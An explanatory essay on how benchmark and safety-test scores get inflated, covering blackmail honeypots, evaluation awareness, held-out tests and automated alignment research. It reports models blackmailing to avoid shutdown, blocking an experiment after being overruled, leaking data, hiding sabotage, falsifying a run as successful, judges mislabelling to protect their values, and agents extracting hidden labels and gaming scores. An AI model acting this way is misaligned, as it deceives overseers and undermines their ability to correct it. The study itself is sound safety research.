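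With a small number of tasks, chance can also affect the result. If the gap between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average gap over 11 tasks would have a standard error of 7.5 points. A difference of 17 points would probably not be pure luck, but the true difference could be 5 points or 30.

The earlier pair of models gives further reason for doubt, since they were close on the index and tied on Epoch's tasks. If OpenAI's preparation for benchmarks explains the gap in November, then OpenAI must have prepared more, or Anthropic less, for versions released only a few months later. Hong and colleagues do list training to the benchmark as one reason why scores overstate usefulness, along with choosing easily graded tasks and designing benchmarks to distinguish new models from old ones rather than to compare models with people. Isolating overfitting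 would require writing new items of equal difficulty for the benchmarks in the index, as Zhang and colleagues did for GSM8K, and checking whether GPT-6.2 Astra's scores fell by more than Fable 5.2's.

### When a ranking is enough

In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He has nonetheless defended their usefulness because the ranking of models can hold up even when their scores do not. The ImageNet replication is the best example, because researchers who had chosen methods by rank had mostly chosen well. On this view, inflated scores do little harm as long as they are all inflated by about the same amount.

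This condition was easier to meet when competitors mostly shared a training set. Hardt's later work with Dominguez-Olmedo and Dorner shows that a ranking can depend on the data developers choose. The researchers gave three families of models the same extra training. Beforehand, the Qwen 1.5 models from the Chinese company Alibaba clearly beat Meta's Llama 2 models, while the Pythia models, from a non-profit research group, did no better than guessing. Afterwards, no family was better than the others after accounting for computing power. The researchers compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The researchers similarly recommend giving all models the same preparation before comparing them.

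Even a perfect ranking would often not be enough for a release decision, because if every model's score is inflated equally, all of them can score above a fixed standard that none of them meets. For example, the two models that ranked highest on Epoch's index were still not good enough to take over Epoch's work.

Flawed items can cause the opposite error when a high score is supposed to trigger safeguards. Suppose a company had decided to restrict access to any model that reached 90% on SWE-bench Verified. The 82 flawed problems could have kept an excellent coding model below 90% if it had not memorized the answers. Contamination would have raised the score towards the threshold, so when a test measures a dangerous capability, this kind of inflation at least errs on the side of caution.

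A company can sometimes replace its threshold with a comparison, for example by requiring that a new model give no more help with weapons than one already on the market. Ranking the two models would then be enough if both had been prepared equally for the test. Giving both models the same training before the test makes sense when measuring dangerous knowledge, because it shows what someone who retrained the model could get out of it. It makes less sense when testing refusals, because training the new model to refuse would produce a different model from the one the company wants to release. Without equal training, however, the comparison favours the newer model whenever its engineers have had longer to work on the test.

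## Selecting models with a safety test compared with training on it

A company can discard every model that fails a safety test, or it can train a model on the test score. Both uses are formative, but a pass is much stronger evidence that a model is safe if the company only discarded failures. Much of what developers do falls between the two.

### From discarding a model to training on its score

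Suppose a test consists of 200 staged situations in which a model could deceive its user to get a job done. The table lists five ways to use the results, starting with the one that puts the least pressure on the score.

| What the developer does | How the test affects the model |
|---|---|
| Discards a model that fails and trains another, without looking at the failures | It decides only whether the company keeps the model |
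| Trains several models and keeps the best scorer | It decides which model the company keeps, and luck helps the winner |
| Studies the failures and redesigns the training | The engineers' explanation of the failures shapes the training |
| Trains on new situations that resemble the test | The model learns how to respond in situations of this kind |
| Trains on the test score itself | The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to raise the score |

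A developer who uses a safety test to discard models that fail, or to keep the best scorer, can only choose among models that her training methods would have produced anyway. The other uses of the test, such as training on it, change what the training produces.

Engineers who redesign the training can do anything from fixing a general weakness to adding examples of the particular lies in the test, and they judge which the model needs. If they train the model on the score instead, they do not make that judgement. The algorithm makes whatever changes raise the score, whether or not they make the model more honest.

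### What a pass is worth

Alignment researchers have debated a simple example of this difference. A company has a long list of ideas for training an aligned model, but only 10% of them work. It also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. A small change to the weights of any misaligned model that fails the test would make it pass while leaving it misaligned.

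The company could save the test for the end of training. It picks an idea at random, trains a model, runs the test, and starts again with another idea if the model fails. Out of 100 models trained this way, 10 are aligned and 9 of those pass. The other 90 are misaligned, and 9 of those pass too. Half of the 18 models that pass are aligned, so the test raises the company's chance of getting an aligned model from 10% to 50%. Getting a model that passes takes five or six training runs on average.

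The company could instead penalise the model during training whenever it fails the test. Nearly every model would then pass. But a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass the test and a much larger one to become aligned, so training will probably make the small change. The chance that a passing model is aligned would be about 10%, the same as with no test. The 50% follows from the arithmetic, but the 10% is an educated guess about how training behaves.

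Both cases fit one formula, Bayes' rule:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × (chance that an aligned model passes ÷ chance that a misaligned model passes)

Suppose the odds that a model is aligned are 1 to 9 before the test, and that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned models pass. If the company only discards failures, an aligned model is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 times as likely to pass as a misaligned one, so a pass raises the odds to even. If the company trains on the test, nearly all misaligned models pass too, so the ratio falls towards 1 and a pass is almost no evidence that a model is aligned.

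The formula shows how much the 50% depends on the numbers in the example. If only 1% of the ideas work and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. If the original example instead used two independent tests, each as good as the first, a model that passed both would have a 90% chance. Real tests are unlikely to be fully independent, though, because a model that gets past one staged scenario will often get past another in the same style.

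The example also assumes that the ideas succeed or fail independently, but ideas from the same research community probably have a lot in common. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that alignment is easy and every idea works, and a 90% chance that it is hard and none does. A model that passes at the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. That chance falls to 10% if the first pass comes after one failure, and to about 1% after two, because each failure is evidence that none of the ideas works. A company that keeps trying ideas until a model passes will get an aligned model 10% of the time, the same as if it had not used the test.

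A milder dependence does less harm. If either 20% of the ideas work or none do, with equal probability, the company gets an aligned model about 35% of the time. So a company that discards failed models should count them, and should trust a pass less the more failures came before it.

A published reply to the argument accepts the formula but points out that training on a test can change both parts of it, weakening the test but also making more of the models aligned. Suppose that training on the test raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 30%, and that aligned models are then only three times as likely to pass as misaligned ones. A model that passes has a 56% chance of being aligned, slightly better than the 50% chance if the company only discards models that fail. If the share rises only to 15%, the chance is 35%, and the company would have done better to use the test only for discarding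 models.

Cost is another consideration in the reply. A company that can afford only one very large training run can't discard five models, so it may care more about making the first one aligned than about measuring accurately how aligned it is. Training on a test might also help more early on, before the model has settled values or can see through the test. A company that can afford several attempts would do better to learn from the failures which ideas to drop than to keep sampling models at random. Dropping ideas means redesigning the training in response to scores, which is a stronger formative use than discarding models.

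The reply is right that the formula alone does not favour either policy. The choice depends on how much training on a test improves the model and how much it weakens the test. Researchers can measure both if they have a second test that the training did not target.

### Training Claude not to blackmail

Anthropic ran such an experiment with its own models. The tests came from its 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*. The company uses that term for cases where a model working on its own takes harmful actions to pursue a goal. In the best-known scenario, the model is an assistant at a fictional company. It reads in the company's emails that it is about to be shut down and that the man responsible is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. The researchers deliberately left the models no ethical way to achieve their goals. Models from several companies often took harmful actions rather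 than fail, though Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

Researchers call such a test a honeypot because it gives the model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. Anthropic later added scenarios in which a model could sabotage a competing AI's research or frame a user for a crime.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of removing this behaviour from Claude Sonnet 4. The model misbehaved in an average of 22% of trials across the three kinds of honeypot. It had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so it could not have read about the scenario.

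The researchers first trained the model on scenarios much like those in the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of situations in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They collected the model's responses, used another model to remove those in which the assistant misbehaved, and trained on the roughly 10,000 that remained. This reduced the rate of misbehavior on the test only from 22% to 15%.

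They then changed the responses by generating them with added instructions, such as to act openly and respect established rules, which they removed before training. The assistant still declined to misbehave, but it was now more likely to discuss its values and obligations than to simply carry on with its work. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the data reduced it to about 1%.

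Finally, the researchers tried training data that looked different from the test. In the "difficult advice" set, a human user faces a dilemma and asks Claude what to do. For example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences act without waiting for human approval. The assistant has no opportunity to misbehave and only has to give good advice. Training on this set produced honeypot results as good as training on the largest set of scenarios similar to the test, with about one twenty-eighth of the data.

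| Data used to train Claude Sonnet 4 further | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, misbehaviour removed | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning added | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same method with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues used an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment to test whether the models had improved more generally. In this assessment, one AI model puts another through a wide range of simulated situations, and a judge model grades the tested model's behaviour. Training on scenarios like the honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour on the assessment. The model trained on difficult advice did best in the assessment's overall category for misaligned behaviour.

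Two models therefore behaved differently elsewhere even though both had a honeypot rate of about 1%. If the honeypots are meant to measure good behaviour in general, most of the fall from 22% to 1% in the model trained on similar scenarios was inflation. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. They still think it is sensible to train directly on a narrow problem, such as a particular trick for getting round refusals, because the test then covers most of what the developer wants to fix.

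The experiment also supports the reply. Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and judged them largely by their honeypot scores, so the test guided the search that led to the difficult advice. They also gave the model that generated the dilemmas a summary of the behaviour they were worried about. This was formative use of the test, and the training they found this way also worked on a broader assessment. It probably helped that the researchers hypothesised from the failures that the model needed to learn why some actions are wrong, and then wrote data to teach that rather than to reproduce the test.

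The first attempt also suggests that a safety test can be hard to game, since ten thousand nearly ideal examples removed only a third of the misbehaviour. The quality of the responses mattered more than their resemblance to the test. In the difficult advice set, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

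Other data that did not resemble the test also helped. The researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and fiction about admirable AIs, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. (These figures cover only blackmail and come from a different starting model, so they don't belong in the table.) The advantage lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety exercises helped a little too, even though the model never needed the tools.

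Anthropic ran this study on its own models, mostly small and medium-sized ones, and Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence of how the methods scale to larger models. The broader assessment also consists of simulations, so it shares some of the honeypots' weaknesses. It is better evidence than the honeypots of how the models behave in unfamiliar situations, but it is not the same as observing them in real use.

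### The two released models

Kutasov and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that Anthropic had trained only two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on scenarios like the honeypots. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, whereas Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed up to 96% of the time.

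Sonnet 4.5 did nearly as well, taking a deceptive action only twice in about 52,000 prompts from the three families of honeypots, according to Anthropic's system card. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the two Claude 4.6 models, which had no training on such scenarios.

This fits the results of the experiment but is weaker evidence, because the newer models differ from Sonnet 4.5 in many other ways. Sonnet 4.5 also scored more than 50% better than Sonnet 4 on the automated assessment's overall measure of misaligned behaviour. Its safety training as a whole clearly did more than suppress blackmail in one kind of story, though the scenarios that resembled the test may have contributed little to the wider improvement.

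### When a model recognises the test

A model might also do well because of evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognizes it is being tested, whether or not it says so. A misaligned model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested will pass more often than it should. If awareness raised the pass rate of misaligned models in the earlier example from 10% to 50%, the chance that a passing model is aligned would fall from 50% to 17%, even if the company had never trained on the test.

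Sonnet 4.5 often remarked on being tested. In about 13% of transcripts from the automated assessment, it refused or objected on the grounds that it was being tested, mostly in unusual or implausible scenarios. Anthropic also published findings from two outside testers. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that Sonnet 4.5 mentioned, unprompted, being in a test in 16.6% of its scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a non-profit organisation, found unambiguous references to testing 58% of the time, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. Apollo could not rule out that the model's low rate of deception came partly from this awareness.

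Anthropic's researchers therefore examined the model's internal activity and identified patterns associated with ideas such as "fake or suspicious content". When the model read honeypot scenarios, several of these patterns were stronger after post-training than before it. The researchers then reran the tests while suppressing such patterns one at a time.

The effect depended on the test:

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentions being tested | Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves | Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves with awareness suppressed | Sonnet 4 misbehaves |
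|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots very similar to the training data | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Framing a user for financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

Sonnet 4.5 lost most of its advantage over Sonnet 4 in the worst case, the honeypots most similar to its training data, but kept nearly all of it on research sabotage. Suppressing random patterns produced no misbehaviour on the honeypots, so general damage to the model doesn't easily explain the result. Anthropic acknowledges, however, that suppression may have impaired the model's reasoning. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions a later experiment that raised Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate in the original scenario from 0% to about 7%.

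These findings suggest that awareness accounts for only part of the improvement. Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to fool its testers. With awareness suppressed, it mostly went along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios rather than pursuing aims of its own. Anthropic thinks recognising a test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles. This is less sinister than deliberate deception, but it can distort a release decision just as much, because users' requests will not always provide that reminder.

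### Whether training on similar scenarios causes awareness

Sonnet 4.5 may have learned to recognise honeypots through training on thousands of them. Anthropic suspects something similar. In the system card, Anthropic says it does not fully know where the behaviour came from, but expects that it is related to the expansion of safety training to behaviours broadly similar to those in the tests.

The timing fits this explanation. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests more often as training went on, and when Anthropic searched the training transcripts, it found these mentions mostly in exercises about models making high-stakes decisions on their own. But the model also changed in other ways over the same period. UK AISI found that Sonnet 4.5 was about as good as earlier models at telling whether a situation was a test when asked directly. So training may have made it more inclined to think about tests,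 rather than better at spotting them.

Anthropic did not train Opus 4.5, a later model, on these honeypots, but its system card reports that the model still remarked on testing at high rates in the blackmail, sabotage and framing scenarios, so training on the honeypots is not the only possible cause of such remarks. The model may have read about the blackmail scenario, which had been public since 2025, or other parts of its safety training may have taught it to recognise such situations. More capable models may also be better at noticing an implausible story.

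A direct test of the conjecture would compare two copies of a model that differ only in whether they trained on the similar scenarios. The copies of Sonnet 4 from Kutasov and colleagues' experiment would be good candidates. The evidence so far shows that awareness grew during training and affects some scores, but not that training on similar scenarios caused the growth.

Whatever the cause, the honeypots lost much of their value as evidence. Anthropic declined to publish full honeypot results for Haiku 4.5 because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. With Opus 4.5, the company stopped using honeypots as its main evidence about agentic misalignment. When Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.5's awareness of being tested, the blackmail rate rose slightly, but the results for sabotage and framing did not change.

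### What newer system cards report

Models still show awareness of being tested. According to the commentary *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 mentioned being tested more often than Opus 4.7 and Mythos did. Results from Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool for automated audits, suggested the opposite, but the company seemed confident that they were wrong.

In June 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 again reported a substantial increase in awareness of being tested over comparable models. Sonnet 5 remarked on being tested in about 6% of transcripts, mostly from the most extreme scenarios. The figure for Sonnet 4.5 was 13%, but the two aren't directly comparable because Anthropic had changed both the scenarios and the model that acted them out. So far, the company has seen only "modest behavioral effects" from this awareness.

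The Sonnet 5 card also compares three kinds of test with records of staff using Claude for programming. Anthropic measured the model's awareness of being tested from its internal activity, and also by asking it how likely each transcript was to be a test. Both methods easily distinguished real use from scenarios in which another AI had simulated every message and tool.

The results for more realistic tests were mixed. When testers built scenarios from real work sessions, the internal measurements did not distinguish them from real use, but the model's own ratings did. When the scenario was invented but the model worked on a real, isolated computer, its ratings did not distinguish the test from real use. Building tests from real sessions therefore seems to make them more convincing, but many of the dangerous situations that testers care about have no real session to build from. UK AISI had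 a similar result when it tested models for sabotage of safety research. It found none, but the models could still reliably tell alignment tests from harmless real use when asked.

### Models that pass the old test on new scenarios

If the perfect blackmail scores reflected generally good behaviour, the newer Claude models should also do well in unfamiliar situations. Lynch and colleagues looked for failures by inventing workplace scenarios, running them on current models from several companies, and adjusting the scenarios when they found something interesting.

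In one scenario, an AI laboratory is about to run an experiment that the model has reason to believe would violate another model's welfare, and colleagues have already overruled the objections it raised. The researchers counted how often the model altered or blocked the experiment without permission. In a second scenario, the founder of a failed company asks the model to tidy up records that show a suspicious payment to himself. In a third, the model works at Anthropic and discovers that the company is about to publish a misleading safety result. The researchers counted how often it sent confidential information to outsiders.

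| Model (20 runs per scenario) | Interfered with the experiment | Tampered with financial records | Leaked confidential information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Claude models that never blackmail in the old test still fail some of the new scenarios. Most of these failures were less alarming than blackmail. Whenever a Claude model interfered with the experiment, it told the team. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and concealed the interference in 11 of them. In one of those 11, it replaced part of the experiment's data with zeros and reported a successful run.

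The rates are rough, since a result of 8 in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate between about 22% and 61%. Lynch and colleagues were also searching for failures and developed some scenarios against particular models, especially Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for the laboratory experiment. They therefore warn against using the figures to rank models.

The failures also don't prove that the perfect blackmail scores were inflated. To show that, someone would have to run older models such as Opus 4 on the new scenarios. If the older models did about as badly as the newer models, that would suggest the improvement on blackmail had not carried over, but if they did much worse, that would suggest much of the improvement was general. The new scenarios also test different weaknesses. A model that blackmails someone does harm to protect itself or its goal, whereas one that blocks an experiment on ethical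 grounds may be too confident in its own moral judgement. Training a model to reason about ethics could reduce the first problem without reducing the second, and might even make the second worse.

A fourth set of experiments tested whether AI judges grade differently when told what the grades are for, which bears directly on formative use. Lynch and colleagues gave judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused on ethical grounds to follow an instruction, such as one to help with mass surveillance. The judges had to label whether the model had followed its instructions, and the correct answer was always no. In one version, the prompt added that Anthropic would use transcripts labelled "no" to train future models out of such behaviour.

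Claude Mythos Preview then gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. Its error rate was 27.8% when the prompt stated no consequence, and 16.7% when the prompt attached this consequence to the wrong label instead. Reversing the consequence lowered Opus 4.8's error rate from 74.4% to 3.3%. Judges from other companies made far fewer errors. However, the researchers had chosen refusals that reflect values Claude models tend to hold, so refusals on other subjects might have produced a different pattern.

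The experiment shows that a formative use can distort a score before anyone has trained on it, if the judge knows about the use and objects to it. A stricter definition of following instructions cut Mythos Preview's error rate from 85.6% to 6.7%, but the model then failed to return a usable label in 75.6% of cases, mostly because it refused to choose one. Anthropic uses its own models to grade safety tests, and Mythos Preview was the judge in Sonnet 5's automated assessment. Grading that assessment is a different task from choosing between two labels, and the experiment does not show that Mythos Preview graded Sonnet 5 wrongly.

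## What makes a test held out, and when holding it out is enough

The new workplace scenarios could reveal failures that the blackmail test missed, partly because nobody had used them to train the Claude models or to choose between versions. A test is held out if it did not influence the training and design choices that people later use it to judge. The same test can therefore be held out for one purpose and not for another. If a company never trains on 300 questions but uses them to pick one of twenty checkpoints, the scores are fair evidence about the average checkpoint but not about the one it picked.

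### What to withhold, and from whom

A developer can learn a lot from a test, such as one that measures whether a model gives away private information, without reading any of its questions. Even so, people often call a test held out because its questions are secret.

| What the developer has | How she can use it to raise the score |
|---|---|
| The items | Train the model on them, or on reworded copies |
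| The format | Train on new items in the same style |
| The scoring rule | Train for whatever earns credit, such as refusing any request that names a person |
| The scores | Keep the changes and checkpoints that happened to do well |
| The knowledge that the test exists | Concentrate on its subject and neglect others |

Testers can try to keep a test's contents out of the training data, away from the model, and away from the people who design its training. Achieving one of these does not guarantee the others. For example, an engineer who has never looked at a public benchmark may still have trained a model on it by accident. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes base models that answered one benchmark problem and then wrote out others from the same test set, with the correct answers. One model continued through the next four problems in order and reproduced a misspelling, "examble".

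Deleting exact copies of the test from the training data may not be enough. *LeakScale* (2026) controlled models' access to test material and found that the effect of exposure extended beyond the exact wording. The effect depended on the model, the benchmark, the kind of exposure and the scoring method.

The model has to read the items to take the test, so testers can only make sure that it hasn't seen them before and try to stop it from recognising that it is being tested. The model's developers are the hardest to keep ignorant of the test, because they talk to testers, read earlier reports and see scores. Double-blind testing is one attempt to solve this problem.

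### Secret answers and unlimited scores

A test can remain secret in one respect and still lose its value as evidence in another. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. In the main task, the strong model had to predict which of two chatbot answers was better. It scored 0 if it did no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it did as well as a model trained on the correct labels. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of adjusting existing methods. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 in five days.

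The researchers had removed the correct labels from the agents' computers. An agent could only send its predictions to a separate program, which returned a score, but it could do this any number of times. In an extreme case, an agent trained models from many random starting points, kept the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation. Agents also worked out how to extract the hidden labels. Each item had only two possible answers, so an agent could change a single prediction and see whether the score rose or fell.

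Wen and colleagues concede that their test set was essentially a validation set. Limiting submissions stopped these tricks only when the limit was very strict, about ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully.

It is unclear how much this inflated the 0.97. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming data that the agents had not used to develop it, though another method failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they adapted the method badly.

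Reporting scores can gradually make a private test less reliable when many people compete on it. ARC Prize, a competition in solving abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), which discusses how competitions protect their tests. If 10,000 equally good entries could each solve 30% of such puzzles, and their luck were independent, the best would score about 48%. Real entries share much of their luck, so luck probably inflated the actual best score far less, but it could do so without anyone seeing a task.

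### A hidden benchmark and a final audit

A later experiment at Anthropic withheld much more from its agents. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes how agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten failures in small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken opinion) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document).

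Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour and receive a score. It could also see the other agents' methods and results. Together the agents proposed 1,601 methods.

For each failure, the agents tried to raise the scores on three to five benchmarks, while the researchers kept one more hidden. The final test was an audit with Anthropic's tool Petri, in which one AI model invented a situation and played it out with the model under test over several turns. A judge model then rated the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safest) to 10.

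For each benchmark that the agents were climbing, the researchers calculated how far a method had moved the model towards a perfect score:

share of the gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent could not succeed by specialising in one benchmark.

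The agents were told the names of the benchmarks they were trying to improve the model's scores on, what each one measured and how the model had scored before training, because human researchers would normally know these things. They did not see the test items. They knew from the briefing that a hidden benchmark existed, but not which one it was, and they did not receive its scores. The researchers stored its data under a user account whose files the agents' programs had no permission to read. Another AI model checked the code of every proposed method and rejected any that used benchmark data.

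Most of the hidden benchmarks had been published, however, and the literature survey that the agents read covered the standard datasets and benchmarks for each failure, so an agent could have known about a hidden benchmark without knowing that the researchers would use it. The researchers also caught ten attempts to build training data that imitated a benchmark's format, though none of these methods reached the top three for the failure it targeted.

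The table gives the best result Chen and colleagues report for each failure on the climbed benchmarks, and describes what was new about the hidden benchmark.

| Failure | Gap closed on the climbed benchmarks | What the hidden benchmark tested |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 96% | Choices between points and ethics in text adventure games |
| Deception | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
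| Prompt injection | 79% | A model that works with tools |
| Jailbreaks (tricks for getting round refusals) | 67% | An unfamiliar family of tricks |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | 57% | A regulation left out of the climbed set |
| Power seeking | 41% | Unfamiliar games from a climbed benchmark |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries for consistency |
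| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 26% | Repeated pushback based on false premises |

On all ten failures, the method with the best climbing score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, so the gains carried over at least partly to tests that had not guided the search. The evidence is stronger for some failures than for others, because moving from chat to work with tools is a bigger change for a model than playing more games from a benchmark it has already improved on. The chart of hidden gains doesn't include percentages, so it is hard to say what share of each improvement carried over.

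Running Petri on every method would have been expensive, so for each failure the researchers first chose whichever of the leading methods scored highest on the hidden benchmark. They point out that this made the hidden benchmark a validation set for that choice and Petri the test, because they had not used Petri's results to select anything.

Using a test to choose the best of a few methods inflates the winner's score only slightly. The benchmarks in the study had about 200 items on average. On a benchmark of that size, the best of three equally good methods with 50% accuracy would score about 3 points too high. The comparison in which all ten leading methods beat the untrained model avoids this error, because those methods had reached first place based only on the climbed benchmarks.

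### How much of the gain was real

The climbing scores have a larger upward bias, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because each is the best of roughly 150 noisy results. Suppose a model scores 50% on four benchmarks of 200 items each, and 150 methods are all equally good. If their luck were independent, the top scorer would average 4.7 points too high across the four benchmarks, which is about 9% of the gap to a perfect score. That much luck can't explain the 82% for deception, but it could account for a third of the 26% for sycophancy. The real bias is probably smaller, since the methods ran on the same items and some were truly better than others.

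Anthropic's summary of the study gives an average of 85% for deception over several runs. The 82% was therefore not a lucky run, but the average has the same bias because each run reported its best method. In 26 of the 39 cases of cheating that the researchers confirmed, agents reran an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score, and one of these cases reached the top three.

The Petri results give a better idea of how much carried over. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model on almost every failure and conversation length. For deception and prompt injection, the researchers also published average ratings from 100 audits per method, enough to calculate the share of the gap closed on Petri, taking a rating of 1 as perfect.

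| Failure | Gap closed on the climbed benchmarks | Petri rating before training | Petri rating after training | Gap closed on Petri |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 82% | 7.5 | 5.7 | 28% |
| Prompt injection | 79% | 8.7 | 2.1 | 86% |

The two kinds of percentage come from different scales, so small differences between them mean little, but the difference for deception is large. Someone who knew only the climbing scores would have expected about the same success on both failures and would have been badly wrong about deception.

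The researchers also audited weaker methods for these two failures. For prompt injection, a method from the middle of the ranking lowered the rating from 8.7 to 2.5, and the winner lowered it by only another 0.4. For deception, the middle method scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7, a difference well within the margin of error. The winners therefore improved on the middle methods little or not at all in the audit. With four methods per failure, Chen and colleagues can't tell whether progress stopped or just became too slow to detect. One deception method at the bottom of the ranking slightly raised the climbing score but had a worse Petri rating than the untrained model, 8.1 against 7.5.

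### Climbing a single benchmark

The gains depended on having several benchmarks to optimize against. When a team of agents worked on only one prompt injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap there. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%).

The researchers repeated this with jailbreaks, giving three teams of eight agents one benchmark each. The typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on the three benchmarks. On the tests a team had not optimised for, its winner's average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. As with the honeypots in *Teaching Claude Why*, a large gain on one test was weak evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

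These agents had not seen the test items, so keeping the items secret did not prevent the inflation. They used the scores alone to find methods that worked on one benchmark's style of attack. A company that keeps its test questions secret but lets engineers work to raise the score all year could get the same result.

A model could also score well on a single benchmark by refusing everything. The researchers rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On one benchmark, the rejected methods closed 80% of the gap and the accepted ones 29%. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests, below the minimum of 58%. The researchers caught this because they also tested harmless requests. A second hidden test of refusals would have missed it, because a model that refuses everything passes that too.

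Their checks on general ability were weaker. A method failed only if the model clearly got worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. Each test had 200 or 300 items, so a drop of less than about 11 points could pass. Scores for following instructions fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them.

### When the audit becomes the target

Petri was a held-out test in the main study, but in a second experiment the agent worked directly to improve the Petri score. The agent, Claude Sonnet 5, was correcting an early checkpoint of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version had closed 65% of the gap. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%.

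The 65% comes from the test that guided the search, so it isn't comparable to the Petri results in the main study. It may still reflect a broad improvement, since Petri covers many situations and the researchers rejected versions that became more aware of being tested or refused more harmless requests. A fair estimate would need another test that the search had not used.

A similar run on an open model with 32 billion parameters suggests how much such checks matter. The highest-scoring version reached 48 on the combined Petri score, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed every check reached 22. If nobody had thought to check for these refusals, the score of 48 would have looked like better alignment.

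A test can also lose value even if no one optimizes against it directly. For example, training a model against one monitor can reduce the effectiveness of another monitor that wasn't used in the training.

### Whether private benchmarks last longer

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, examined 60 text benchmarks and did not find that private ones remained useful for longer than public ones. One might expect this difference if secrecy protects a benchmark.

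To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues divide the top model's lead over the fifth-ranked model by the standard error of that lead. If the result is R, the saturation index is exp(−R²), which is 1 when the two models tie and approaches 0 as R grows. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. The private benchmarks were about as saturated as the public ones, and Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark makers not to rely on secrecy alone.

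That advice is sensible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the data would be compatible with a true rate from 7% to 93%. The index also depends heavily on how it treats test size. It counts a test of 10,000 items as if it had 100, so that very large tests don't dominate. If the top model scores 90% on such a test and the fifth scores 88%, the index is 0.82, which counts as high. With the usual standard error, it would be almost 0.

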